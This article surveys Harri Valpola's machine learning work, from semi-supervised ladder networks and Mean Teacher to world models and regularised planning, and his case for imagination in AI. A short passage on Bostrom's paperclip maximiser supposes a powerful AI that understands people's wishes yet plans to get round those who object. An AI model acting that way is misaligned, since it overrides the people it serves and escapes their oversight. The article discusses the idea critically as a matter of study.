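# Harri Valpola on the path to artificial general intelligence: world models, imagination and System 2 thinking

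## What Valpola thought neural networks lacked, 2007 to 2017

Harri Valpola is a Finnish machine learning researcher and entrepreneur who argued, around 2017, that pattern recognition alone would not produce general artificial intelligence. According to Business Finland's press release *Imagining the future of artificial intelligence* (2018), he taught and studied "artificial brains" for ten years at what is now Aalto University, helped set up the robotics company ZenRobotics in 2007, and worked at The Curious AI Company from 2015. In *Research of Harri Valpola*, he attributes a gap in his publications to ZenRobotics, where he concentrated on applying machine learning in the real world until the product was nearly ready in 2014. He then returned to research. In a 2026 conversation described in Aalto University's *Podcast about artificial intelligence*, Valpola says that artificial general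 intelligence is already here.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can, though there is no agreed test for it. Valpola worked with neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network makes few errors. The best image classifiers of the early 2010s learned from labelled data, meaning examples that somebody has marked with the right answer. Valpola's wider argument also involves world models, which are learned models that predict what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. It also uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic thinking such as recognising a face, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate thinking such as working out a route. Up to 2017, Valpola's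 published work dealt mostly with two more basic complaints, that networks needed too many labels and that they had no good way of representing an object.

### Waste on a conveyor belt

ZenRobotics built robots that pick pieces of metal, wood, stone and concrete out of waste moving past on a belt. A system that knows only what people have shown it is poorly suited to this work. Kujala (2015) writes in *Picking a Conveyor Clean by an Autonomously Learning Robot* that anything "can (and probably will) appear on the conveyor eventually", and the objects land in random piles. The robots then in service had learned to grasp from human annotations and reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Another paper from the company, *Classifying and sorting cluttered piles of unknown objects with robots* (2016), gives a practical objection to annotation, which is that engineers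 may have to rewrite the picking logic or put the robot through laborious retraining if they change the gripper's shape or add a joint.

A robot arm also gathers experience slowly. The 2016 paper gives a time of just under 1.8 seconds to identify, pick and throw an object, or about 50,000 attempts a day for one machine that never stops. A program learning a board game can play against itself in simulation on as many computers as its owner will pay for. Business Finland's press release opens with the example of software from Google's DeepMind, which it says needed 40 days to become the best Go player ever, but in a game whose rules don't change. The comparison is the press release's rather than Valpola's. His quoted complaint is that "the AI we have today is unable to handle new situations".

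Both ZenRobotics papers appeared after Valpola had started Curious AI, so they are better evidence of the problem ZenRobotics faced than of what he concluded from it. His own paper from the ZenRobotics period, *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning* (Valpola, 2014), never mentions waste, but it starts from the same shortage of labels, which are hard to produce, while unlabelled data are often plentiful.

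### Learning from data without labels

In 2014, Valpola argued that learning from photographs themselves, and not only from their labels, ought to help neural networks. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries less than 10 bits of information, while the photograph carries several orders of magnitude more. Yet by then, networks trained only on labelled data were doing as well as, or better than, networks first trained on unlabelled data, which Valpola called somewhat embarrassing for the field.

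His explanation was that the two sorts of learning have conflicting aims, since a method that learns without labels usually tries to keep as much information about the input as it can, while a classifier has to discard most of it. Valpola wanted to use unlabelled data more narrowly, to find features that occur alongside those the labels had shown to matter. For example, if a few labelled pictures have taught a network that an eye is a good sign of a face, it can learn from unlabelled pictures that features such as noses, ears and mouths tend to appear with eyes. The network will then still find the face when sunglasses hide the eyes.

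The standard tool for learning without labels was the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into an internal code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In an ordinary autoencoder, all the information needed to rebuild the input passes through the top layer, so a unit that represents "face" is useless unless the same layer also stores the face's position, size and angle. Valpola's ladder network adds sideways connections, like rungs, between the half that compresses and the half that rebuilds. The lower layers can then hold the details, and the upper layers can drop them. The first tests were small and used artificial data. In one, the network had to recover ten hidden signals from a mixture, and a perfect score was 1. It averaged 0.981 with the sideways connection. Without it, after the same amount of training, the average was 0.619, hardly better than random guessing.

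Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*, then brought labels in. Semi-supervised learning is the name for this mixture of many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones. Training on one image goes as follows. The image passes up through an ordinary classifier twice, once clean and once with random noise added to the input and to every layer. A second network, the decoder, works downwards from the noisy top layer. At each level it combines the noisy activations there, which arrive by the sideways connection, with its own estimate from the level above, and it guesses what the clean activations were. The gap between the guess and the clean value is an error that the system can compute for any image. If the image has a label, the classifier's error on that label joins the total:

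$$C = -\log P(\tilde{y} = t \mid x) + \sum_l \lambda_l \,\lVert z^{(l)} - \hat{z}^{(l)} \rVert^2$$

Here $t$ is the correct label for the image $x$, $\tilde{y}$ is the noisy output, $z^{(l)}$ is the clean activations of layer $l$, and $\hat{z}^{(l)}$ is the decoder's estimate of them. The researchers choose the weights $\lambda_l$. An unlabelled image contributes only the second part.

The noise is what makes this work. Without it the decoder could copy whatever comes in sideways and learn nothing. With it, the decoder has to learn what clean activations usually look like. For a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, the best guess from a noisy reading $\tilde{z}$ is

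$$\hat{z} = v\tilde{z} + (1 - v)\mu, \qquad v = \frac{\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected value, $\sigma_z^2$ the natural variation and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the noise. The noisier the reading, the more the guess leans on expectation. In the ladder network the layer above supplies $\mu$ and $v$, so training favours upper layers that help to predict the lower ones. (There is a trap, in that a constant is trivially easy to restore. Rescaling each layer to a fixed mean and spread closes it off.)

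On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the full ladder network misread 1.06% of test images after training with 100 labels. The same classifier without the decoder misread 21.74%, and the best earlier method 2.12%. This was a striking result in 2015, although Rasmus and colleagues say in a footnote that they tuned the system on 10,000 further labelled digits, which someone with only 100 labels would not have. Denoising only the input layer gave an error of 1.09%, so denoising the other layers added almost nothing on this test. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the group tried only a simplified version that denoises the top layer, and the gain was modest.

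In the magazine profile *Curious Finnish startup researches third wave of AI*, Koskenlaakso (2018) reports the result without the footnote, writing that the system learned handwritten digits "from just ten examples". That means ten labelled examples of each digit, on top of tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. In the profile, Valpola compares this to a child whose mother says what a dog looks like a couple of times and perhaps corrects a mistake ("That's not a dog, that's a sheep"), though he mentions that the child also needs plenty of raw observation.

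Curious AI's second method dropped the decoder. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, start from the idea that a small disturbance to a picture should not change the answer. One can therefore show a network two disturbed versions of an unlabelled picture and penalise any disagreement between its answers. The weakness is that the network is then learning from its own guesses, and a wrong guess can entrench itself. Mean Teacher's remedy is to take the guesses from a steadier source. It keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. At each training step both receive the same picture with different noise, and ordinary training adjusts the student to be right on labelled pictures and to agree with the teacher on all of them. The teacher does no training of its own. Its weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta$:

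$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_t$$

Tarvainen and Valpola used $\alpha = 0.999$ for most of the training, which makes the average cover roughly the last thousand steps. Early on they used 0.99, so that the student's poor initial weights would fade quickly from the teacher's average. An earlier method, Temporal Ensembling, averaged the network's predictions for each picture and could update them only once per pass through the dataset, which made it unwieldy for large datasets.

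The table compares the error rates, in per cent, from training on the labelled images alone with those from training that also used the unlabelled ones. SVHN is a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs.

| Method | Dataset | Labels | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder network (Rasmus and colleagues) | MNIST | 100 | 21.74 | 1.06 |
| Ladder network | MNIST | 1,000 | 5.70 | 0.84 |
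| Ladder network, simplified | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 23.33 | 20.40 |
| Mean Teacher (Tarvainen and Valpola) | SVHN | 250 | 27.77 | 4.35 |
| Mean Teacher | SVHN | 1,000 | 12.32 | 3.95 |
| Mean Teacher | CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 20.66 | 12.31 |

With 500 labels and more than half a million unlabelled images from SVHN, Mean Teacher's error was 2.46%, about the same as the 2.50% it reached when all 73,257 images of the main training set had labels. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Tarvainen and Valpola cut the best reported error using a tenth of the labels from 35.24% to 9.11%. Some of that drop probably comes from a more modern network, since changing the network alone cut Mean Teacher's error on CIFAR-10 from 12.31% to 6.28%. The paper also reports that a rival method, Virtual Adversarial Training, did better with the older type of network, narrowly on SVHN with 1,000 labels and clearly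 on CIFAR-10 with 4,000.

So the complaint about labels had a workable answer by 2017, at least for sorting pictures into known classes. Other groups were making progress too. *An overview of proxy-label approaches for semi-supervised learning* notes that Amazon's annual letter to shareholders credited semi-supervised methods with a fortyfold cut in the labelled data needed for the same gain in accuracy. These methods did not solve the problem with new situations, because a network that needs 250 labels to learn to read house numbers can still read only house numbers.

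### Features without objects

Valpola gave a seminar at Aalto in 2017. Its published abstract, *Future AI* from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), mentions the semi-supervised results and then describes "an even more important blocker" on the way to advanced AI, which was the inability of neural networks at the time "to properly represent objects and their interactions". The networks represented the world as a collection of features, but according to the abstract, communication, reasoning and complex decisions also need objects.

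Suppose a network has units for red, blue, square and circle. A red square beside a blue circle switches on all four, and so does a blue square beside a red circle, so the active units don't show which colour belongs with which shape. A network can get round this by having a separate unit for each combination, but it then needs a great many units and has to learn each combination afresh.

Curious AI had already made a start on the problem. Greff, Rasmus and colleagues (2016), in *Tagger*, with Valpola among them, built a network that learns to divide its input into groups without anyone telling it what the groups are. Tagger runs several copies of one network side by side, all with the same weights. Copy $k$ holds a guess at what its own object looks like and a mask, $m_{k,j}$, which gives the probability that input element $j$ (a pixel, say) belongs to that object. For each pixel the masks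 add up to one. The system receives a noisy image and has to restore the clean one by adding up the copies' predictions, each weighted by its mask:

$$q(x_j) = \sum_k m_{k,j}\, q(x_j \mid g_{k,j})$$

where $g_{k,j}$ stands for the assignment of pixel $j$ to group $k$. The masks start out random. After each round every copy gets back the error that remains in its share of the image, along with a measure of how well it explains each pixel compared with the other copies, and it revises both guess and mask. Nobody rewards the system for finding objects. Splitting the image along its objects simply makes the noise easier to remove.

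The first test used small black-and-white images of three overlapping triangles and squares. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the shapes, Tagger scored 0.79, or 0.97 with a different way of normalising the layers, against 0.61 for an earlier method. The harder test stacked two handwritten digits, each filled with a striped texture, on a striped background. With 50,000 labelled images, Tagger's error was 7.9%, compared with 12.6% for a convolutional network, which is designed for images, and 41.1% for a plain ladder network. With 1,000 labels, Tagger reached 24.9%, while the convolutional network did no better than guessing. In an informal trial, the best of five human volunteers scored around 30% and took more than half a minute per image. Greff and colleagues could also delete the front digit's group and have the network fill in what lay behind it. A network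 that stores only a pool of features has no obvious way to do this.

These pictures are artificial, though, and Tagger addresses only half of the complaint in the seminar abstract, because it treats the groups as independent of one another. Greff and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic in many cases and leave relations between objects to future work. They hypothesize that a hierarchy of Taggers might represent these relations. The problem is still open in the abstract a year later, which describes Curious AI as working on "neuro-symbolic" representations that will "hopefully" let networks understand objects and their interactions.

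Prémont-Schwarz, Ilin and colleagues, again including Valpola, next turned to movement. In *Recurrent Ladder Networks* (2017), they gave the ladder network a memory that carries over from one moment to the next, and put it inside Tagger so that motion could help to tell objects apart. In their clearest experiment, which needs no grouping, a digit drifts behind a row of bars for five frames, never wholly visible, and the network has to identify it and predict each next frame. The full system had an error rate of 0.74%, practically the same as the 0.71% of a classifier that received the best possible reconstruction of the digit. Without the prediction task, the error rate doubled to 1.51%, which the paper attributes to the lack of any pressure on the network "to develop a good world model". In one example, the network classifies a half-hidden digit as a five and predicts that the five's top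 bar will emerge from behind an obstacle. When the bar does not appear, the network switches to a three and correctly predicts a part of the three that has not yet been visible.

This is a small example of expectation, surprise and revision, all learned from raw frames. But the network's outputs don't affect how the digit drifts. The model includes no actions, so it has nothing to plan yet.

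## The public case for imagination and System 2, 2017 to 2020

From about 2017, Valpola's talks and interviews shifted in focus from recognising things to choosing how to act on them. In May 2018 he told Business Finland, the state innovation agency that supported Curious AI, "We are looking for a computer that can imagine." Imagination here means using a world model to predict the likely results of actions before taking any of them.

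The fullest account of his reasoning comes from a talk he gave that year at the Finnish business festival The SHIFT. The printed record of the talk is the organisers' write-up, which is nearly all paraphrase, so the wording is theirs even where the ideas are probably his. Together with the Business Finland interview, it gives roughly this argument:

1. Most AI systems of the time did only System 1 thinking.
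2. System 1 fails when the situation is new.
3. People cope with new situations by imagining what different actions would lead to.
4. So an AI as general as a person needs a learned world model to imagine with, and deliberate planning to choose among the outcomes.

The write-up includes the first premise, with image recognition as the example. Valpola expressed the second himself when he said that the AI of 2018 was "unable to analyse what is happening and the reasons". The third is the least explicit, because the write-up mentions only that people can adjust their decisions to the world around them. The idea that they do this by imagining has to be taken from the interview.

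A ladder network can read a handwritten digit it has never seen, so new examples of a familiar kind are no obstacle. Business Finland gives a change in the rules of a game as an example of something harder. According to The SHIFT's write-up, neural networks could predict events but could not pick the best approach "based on knowing the desired result alone", and had to try options and improve on them step by step. A driver who has memorised which way to turn at each junction is stuck if a road closes, but a driver with a map can work out another route, and can use the same map to reach a different destination. A world model is like the map, and planning is like working out the route.

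The argument is weakest in its step from people to machines. Even if people cope with new situations by imagining, a machine might manage some other way, for instance by learning from so many situations that few are new to it. Valpola's best answer is his remark about old data from a chemical plant, since a large stock of past examples goes out of date where the world keeps changing.

A year after Valpola's talk at The SHIFT, deep learning pioneer Bengio (2019) made a similar diagnosis in his talk *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. He argued that past progress had come mostly from static datasets and System 1 tasks, and that new tools were opening the way to System 2 tasks such as reasoning. Neither he nor Valpola invented the comparison with Kahneman's two systems.

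### AlphaGo and the rules of Go

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, does not fit the first premise well, because it clearly plans ahead. The SHIFT's write-up describes it as having System 1 and a "near-System 2".

AlphaGo's System 1 consists of neural networks. One proposes promising moves, and another estimates who will win from a given position. Both produce their outputs immediately. DeepMind first trained the move-proposing network to predict the moves in records of human games, which the write-up loosely describes as calculating "a median for human players", and then improved it by having it play against itself.

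The deliberate part is a search through possible continuations. At each position $s$ the search follows the move $a$ with the highest score, which in simplified form is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the first network gives the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, $Q$ is the average result of those tries, and $c$ is a constant. The search begins with the moves the network favours, but the second term shrinks with every try, so a favoured move has to produce good results to keep its place. Suppose that $c$ is 1 and that the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2. If four tries of the first move bring an average result of only 0.05, its score falls to 0.17 and the search turns to the second. When the time is up, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

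All of this depends on predicting what the board will look like after each move. That is easy in Go, because adding the new stone and removing any captured stones gives an exact prediction, however far ahead the search looks. DeepMind's programmers could write those rules into AlphaGo. The SHIFT's write-up does not explain why this makes the system only "near" System 2, but it immediately contrasts Go with the real world, where a massive number of rules govern outcomes. No programmer can write them all down, so Curious AI intended to combine planning with models that the system had learned.

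A talk abstract on World Wide, a site that lists academic seminars, presents AlphaZero as a case study in combining System 1 and System 2, without the qualifier "near". AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, needed no human games but was still given the rules. Both programs have System 2 if it simply means deliberate search. Valpola's argument requires more than that, because he cared about situations in which nobody had supplied the rules.

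DeepMind soon removed this limitation for games. Its MuZero program, from late 2019, learned its own model for looking ahead and still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero is among the papers listed with a long interview Valpola gave in May 2020, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Harri Valpola* (2020). The podcast's list of topics includes System 1 and System 2, planning, and the question "Where does the simulator come from?", but it doesn't include his answers. MuZero supports the claim that learned models and planning belong together, but it learned from a huge number of games, and a factory can't be run millions of times to gather that much experience.

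### A coworker for a chemical plant

Curious AI had two pilot projects in 2018. One was a system to understand documents, which The SHIFT's write-up describes as a way to save people time on data entry. This is useful, but a system can do much of it by recognising patterns. The other was a system to help a human operator control an industrial process, which is a much better test of the argument about imagination. Both were part of the plan for what the company called a digital coworker, an AI that helps a person with knowledge work or process control. In Koskenlaakso's profile, Valpola calls the digital coworker "the final product we are developing".

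Business Finland gives the example of a chemical plant with hundreds of components that produce thousands of measurements every day. The system would observe the plant, learn how it works, and help the operator improve its performance. Valpola described teams of people and computers in which each side could ask the other "What do you mean?" or "What would happen if we did this?"

Answering the second question requires imagination. Suppose an operator wants more output and proposes to run a reactor five degrees hotter. The system would start from the plant's current readings, enter the change into its world model and run the model forward hour by hour. It might predict higher output for two hours and then dangerous pressure in a tank downstream. The operator could then ask about a smaller increase, or about opening a valve as well. The first question matters too, because "more output" could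 mean more today or more over the month, and the best action may differ between the two.

Pattern recognition would not be enough here, even with perfect records. If operators have always opened a valve when the pressure was high, the records will show open valves and high pressure together. A system that learned only this association could predict high pressure whenever the valve is open, and wrongly advise keeping it shut. To answer the operator, the system has to separate the valve's effect from the operators' reasons for opening it. The SHIFT's write-up states the same requirement in general terms, describing an AI that can "learn cause and effect" and predict what an action might bring about.

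Valpola told Business Finland that even twenty years of process data would not be enough, because the plant would have changed too much in that time and would keep changing. Engineers replace pumps, equipment wears out and raw materials vary. A model fitted to all twenty years would partly describe a plant that no longer exists, but the past few months alone would provide little data. The ladder network and Mean Teacher used plentiful unlabelled data to make up for a shortage of labels. In the plant, relevant data of any kind are scarce, so the system has to learn quickly from what it has and keep learning as the plant changes.

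The proposed coworker was in one respect less ambitious than the argument for System 2, because the computer would only have to predict, while a person would suggest the actions and judge the results. In The SHIFT's account, the system passes its prediction to a human, who can then make a better decision. Keeping a person in this role also gives some protection against a faulty model, because an experienced operator may notice an absurd forecast.

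Planning by computer is riskier, because a program that searches thousands of possible plans for the best predicted result will tend to pick one whose prediction is too optimistic. By 2020 Curious AI had published a paper on this problem. The description of the interview on Machine Learning Street Talk mentions planning algorithms "that exploit inaccuracies in their world models" and the difficulty of modelling sewage filters and paper mills. So the company was still working on industrial processes two years after the pilots, and an accurate enough model was still hard to get.

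### How and when general AI would arrive

Valpola called general AI "a lofty goal" in 2018 and noted that "narrow AI is all the rage". He told Business Finland that general AI would not "come out of some research lab" but would "emerge from a long succession of increasingly complex systems". Under his plan, Curious AI would put its pilots on the market and develop them further as it learned which problems needed solving. It would also combine many components, some trained with labels and some without, into what Valpola called a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind rather than a single skill.

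Starting with customers is sensible because plant operators bring researchers problems such as worn pumps and ambiguous requests. A research group can spend years on a board game, with its fixed rules and clear score, without meeting either. But customers usually pay for a solution to their own problem, and the easiest solution is often a narrow system that does one job well. Successive products could therefore become more complex without becoming more general.

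Valpola also described laboratories as playing a larger part in research than he does in this remark. In *Finland is making the most of artificial intelligence*, a 2018 thisisFINLAND magazine article, he divides the history of AI into three waves. In the first, from the 1960s, programmers wrote the rules. The second is supervised machine learning, which produced speech and image recognition. The third is autonomous AI, which according to the article was just emerging. No product used it yet, though research labs had had "working prototypes for some time".

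According to the article, it may take several decades for machine intelligence to surpass that of human beings. This sentence appears between two of Valpola's remarks, but it is not in quotation marks and may be the journalist's. The article does quote him as saying that digital coworkers, which use "a simpler form of AI", would be around "much sooner". Surpassing people is also a higher standard than AGI, which only has to match them. No known statement by Valpola from these years, in the Finnish press or elsewhere, gives a date for AGI. In 2026 he was claiming that it had already arrived, according to Aalto University's *New podcast explores Finnish contributions to artificial intelligence*.

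Valpola's long-term picture was of many AI systems in contact with one another. The SHIFT's organisers wrote on its speaker page that he "dreams of a big picture of the internet of beautiful AI minds", but didn't explain the phrase. Their write-up of the talk describes a more practical version, in which a large network of AI coworkers collaborate with each other, support human decisions and take over mundane tasks. It is unclear from either text whether the network would count as a general intelligence or whether each member would already have to be one. The 2017 FCAI abstract had listed communication among the tasks that require representing objects, so collaboration between the systems would depend on solving that problem.

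Valpola's two public descriptions of the coworker's purpose are in tension. At The SHIFT, he summed up his hopes by saying that "by building more human-like AI, we are allowing humans to be more human". He told Koskenlaakso that the technology, when scaled up, "may allow the automation of human knowledge work". An AI that helps engineers may contain much the same world model as one that replaces them, but the effects on the engineers would be very different.

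Valpola also gave a keynote at Slush, the Helsinki start-up conference, in 2017. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Harri Valpola* gives its title as *Augmenting Human Capabilities to New Dimensions* and lists a TEDxHelsinki talk, *Can we build human-like AI? Should we?* The Slush title would suit the coworker idea, but neither talk has a published text to show what he argued.

### The paperclip maximiser

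The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were powerful enough, it would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, and people would be in the way. Valpola dismissed this scenario because he thought a system able to take over the world would also understand what people want.

This follows from his view of intelligence. To take over, a system would have to plan, and planning requires a world model. A model good enough to outwit people would have to include people and their wishes, so the system could hardly believe that its owner wanted the planet turned into paperclips.

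But understanding a wish does not mean acting on it. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand a victim's hopes very well. A planner looks for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. The world model supplies the prediction, and the goal determines what counts as best. If the goal is to make paperclips, a better model of people helps the system predict more accurately who will object and how to get round them, but it does not change the goal.

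Valpola's point still partly applies to a narrower danger, that a machine will take a careless instruction literally. An AI coworker that can ask "What do you mean?" is less likely to make that mistake, but its builders would also have to train it to pursue what the person says they meant.

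## Planning with a learned world model: the method and its results

In 2017 Valpola said that neural networks could predict what an action would lead to, but that nobody could run them backwards to find the action that would achieve a goal. He said Curious AI had solved this problem in work it had not yet released.

Working backward from a goal to actions is hard partly because different actions can achieve the same goal. A walker can take the next step with either foot, but a network trained to give a single answer may give something halfway between the two, which would make the walker fall. The usual solution is trajectory optimization, in which a planner starts with a sequence of actions and keeps changing it to improve the predicted result. This can be quick, because the calculation used to adjust a network's weights during training can also be used to adjust its inputs.

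It was already possible to work back from a goal to an action, but the resulting actions were often nonsense. Curious AI's papers from 2018 and 2019 deal with that problem. It is unclear whether they contain the solution Valpola had in mind in 2017.

### How a planner finds a model's errors

The best-known example of the underlying weakness involves a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph of a panda and worked out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would increase the error of an image classifier called GoogLeNet. They then moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

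$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to the image $x$, $J$ is the classifier's error given its weights $\theta$ and the correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change, which in this case is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A person can't see the difference. GoogLeNet labelled the original image correctly but labelled the altered one a gibbon with high confidence, as described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

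Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes to a network's inputs add up when they all push the output the same way. Suppose a unit has 100,000 inputs with weights of about 0.01, and each input changes by 0.007. If every change pushes the unit's output upwards, the output rises by about 7. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the output typically moves by about 0.02. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail on an input that somebody has searched for.

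A planner carries out such a search. It keeps the world model's weights fixed and changes the input, here a sequence of actions, to maximise the predicted reward. If the model wrongly predicts an enormous reward for some peculiar sequence, the search will tend to find it. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), with Valpola as the last author, write in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*: "Planning is effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model." They add that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to find these errors.

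Boney and colleagues' first demonstration used a simulated chemical reactor, a small version of the plant in Valpola's plans for a digital coworker. Three valves control two feeds and an outlet. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kilopascals. They trained a network on about half a million steps of operation under a conventional control system, then planned the next 30 hours by following the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. The plan moved the valves abruptly and broke the pressure limit, and the results in the simulator were far from the model's predictions. A shortage of data can't explain this, because each step in the plan represents six minutes, and at that rate the training data covered more than five years.

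### Penalising unfamiliar plans

A learned model is most reliable near the data it learned from, so the remedy in the 2019 paper is to keep the planner close to those data. The whole procedure is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, which means learning to act by first learning a world model and then using it to choose actions. It goes as follows:

1. Act at random for a while and record the observations and actions.
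2. Train a world model on the records to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. Train a second network on the same records to recognise familiar behaviour.
3. Search for a sequence of actions with a high predicted reward and a low penalty for unfamiliarity.
4. Carry out only the first action, observe the result and plan again.
5. When the episode ends, add the new records to the old ones and go back to step 2.

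Planning again after every action limits the damage from bad predictions, because a fresh observation soon corrects them. What was new in the paper was the penalty in step 3. The planner maximises

$$G_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H} r(o_\tau, a_\tau) + \alpha \log p(o_t, a_t, \ldots, o_{t+H}, a_{t+H})$$

The sum is the reward $r$ predicted from observations $o$ and actions $a$ over the next $H$ steps. The probability $p$ measures how likely the trajectory is, based on past experience, and its logarithm is strongly negative for an unfamiliar trajectory. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much familiarity counts relative to reward.

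Boney and colleagues scored a trajectory by adding up the log-probabilities of short, overlapping windows, each a few steps long at most, rather than judging it as a whole. A plan can therefore be new overall as long as every short stretch of it resembles something in the records, just as a new route can consist entirely of familiar roads. This makes the method compatible with Valpola's argument that the purpose of imagination is to handle new situations.

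That leaves the question of how to estimate the probability. Another neural network could learn it, but that network would have errors too, and the planner would find them. Boney and colleagues chose a denoising autoencoder, a network trained, like the ladder network's decoder, to restore clean data from a corrupted copy. Here the denoising gives the planner a direction to follow. If the noise is bell-shaped with variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible denoiser $g$ satisfies

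$$\frac{g(x) - x}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log p(x)$$

where $p$ now describes the data with noise added. A denoiser moves an odd input towards more typical ones, so its correction points towards higher probability. The planner can follow that correction without anyone having to calculate the probability itself.

Take a plan that consists of a single number, $a$. Past actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25, so the noisy data have variance 1.25. The best denoiser shrinks every reading by a fifth, to $0.8a$. Its correction is $-0.2a$, and dividing by 0.25 gives $-a/1.25$. Now suppose that the model is flawed and predicts a reward equal to $a$, however large $a$ becomes. Without a penalty the planner pushes $a$ as far as the equipment allows, say to 10, which is ten standard deviations from the average past action. With a weight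 of 1, it stops where the pull of the reward and the pull of the penalty balance:

$$1 - \frac{a}{1.25} = 0, \qquad a = 1.25$$

That is larger than most past actions but still within the range the model has learned from. Doubling the weight would bring $a$ down to 0.625. The penalty stops the planner from acting on the model's prediction of a reward of 10 for an action of 10, but it doesn't correct that prediction.

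Real movements don't follow a neat bell curve. When Boney and colleagues fitted one to data from a simulated running robot and used it as the penalty, the planner kept getting stuck in poor solutions. It did much better with the denoising autoencoder.

The experiments also took a shortcut. They subtracted the squared size of the denoiser's correction, $\lVert g(x) - x \rVert^2$, from the predicted reward instead of using the correction as a gradient. In the example above, this only means that the weight has to be ten times larger. With other data, it can mislead. If past actions cluster around −3 and +3, the two clusters pull equally on an action of 0, so the denoiser leaves it where it is. The penalty is then zero, even though such actions are almost absent from the data. The paper argues that planning will not exploit the denoiser's own errors because the denoiser learns the gradient directly,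 but that argument fits the gradient formula better than the shortcut.

On the simulated reactor, the penalised plan reached the production target in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controllers, and the simulator followed the prediction closely. Of the published experiments, this is the closest to a test of the digital coworker. However, the simulated reactor never aged, and Boney and colleagues list changing environments among their unsolved problems.

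### Results on simulated robots

The main tests were five standard tasks in a physics simulator. In Cartpole, the program swings up a pole and balances it on a moving cart. Reacher and Pusher use a robot arm with seven joints. Half-cheetah is a two-legged runner with six joints, and Ant is a four-legged one with eight. The program is given the formula for the reward, so it doesn't have to learn it.

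Boney and colleagues compared their method with PETS, a 2018 method that had the best reported results on every task except Ant. PETS trains several networks and samples predictions from all of them, so the planner is less able to exploit any one network's errors. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which tries many random action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. Boney and colleagues trained three PETS models on Half-cheetah for 300 episodes each, then planned with this search and with Adam, a standard gradient method.

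| Search method | Penalty | Average score on Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| Cross-entropy | Denoising | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | None | Failed |
| Adam | Denoising | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

The penalty helped most clearly with Adam. Without it, Adam's plans drove the simulator into unstable states, and with it, Adam scored higher than the original PETS. The gain for the cross-entropy method is less certain because it is smaller than the spread of the scores. The penalty made no noticeable difference on Cartpole, where the planner controls only one number and the model soon becomes accurate. This fits the panda example, in which the error came from adding up many small changes.

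In a further experiment, the program learned each task from scratch, using one network instead of the several in PETS. It learned to run effectively as Half-cheetah and as Ant within a couple of episodes, each lasting 1,000 steps, or about 50 seconds of simulated time. It also learned faster than PETS on Cartpole and Reacher, while on Pusher all the methods did about equally well. Part of this advantage came from training the model longer. Boney and colleagues made at least 100 passes through the data after each episode, where PETS made five, and with that change alone a single network without any penalty did almost as well as PETS. Adding the penalty improved the results further.

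After about ten episodes, however, the program stopped improving, and with more experience PETS overtook it.

Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) dealt with the shortcut later the same year in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, which Valpola did not co-author. Their network outputs a single number for each transition, called its energy, which is low for familiar transitions and high for unfamiliar ones. They train it so that the slope of the energy gives the denoising correction. An action in the gap between two clusters then has a high energy, so a planner that only compares scores can use the penalty properly. On the pre-trained PETS models the change made little difference, with a score of 13,052 against 12,967. It helped more when the program learned from scratch. Ant walked reasonably well after 3.3 minutes of experience, and Half-cheetah performed well after 16.6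 minutes. PETS and the best model-free methods, which learn by trial and error without a world model, still did better on Half-cheetah in the long run.

### Staying near known data and exploring

Both papers suggest that the early halt happens because a planner that avoids the unfamiliar doesn't gather the data that would make it familiar. If Half-cheetah could run faster with a gait it has never tried, the model can't predict the benefit, and the penalty discourages the planner from trying that gait. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues found some support for this when they added random noise to the chosen actions. The program then went on to beat its early scores, and its long-run performance improved greatly.

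In *Improving Model-Based Control and Active Exploration with Reconstruction Uncertainty Optimization*, Di Palo and Valpola (2018) had already proposed a more deliberate solution. They trained an autoencoder to reproduce short stretches of past observations and actions, and used its error as a measure of unfamiliarity. The program plans for high reward and low unfamiliarity when performing a task, and for high unfamiliarity when it needs to learn.

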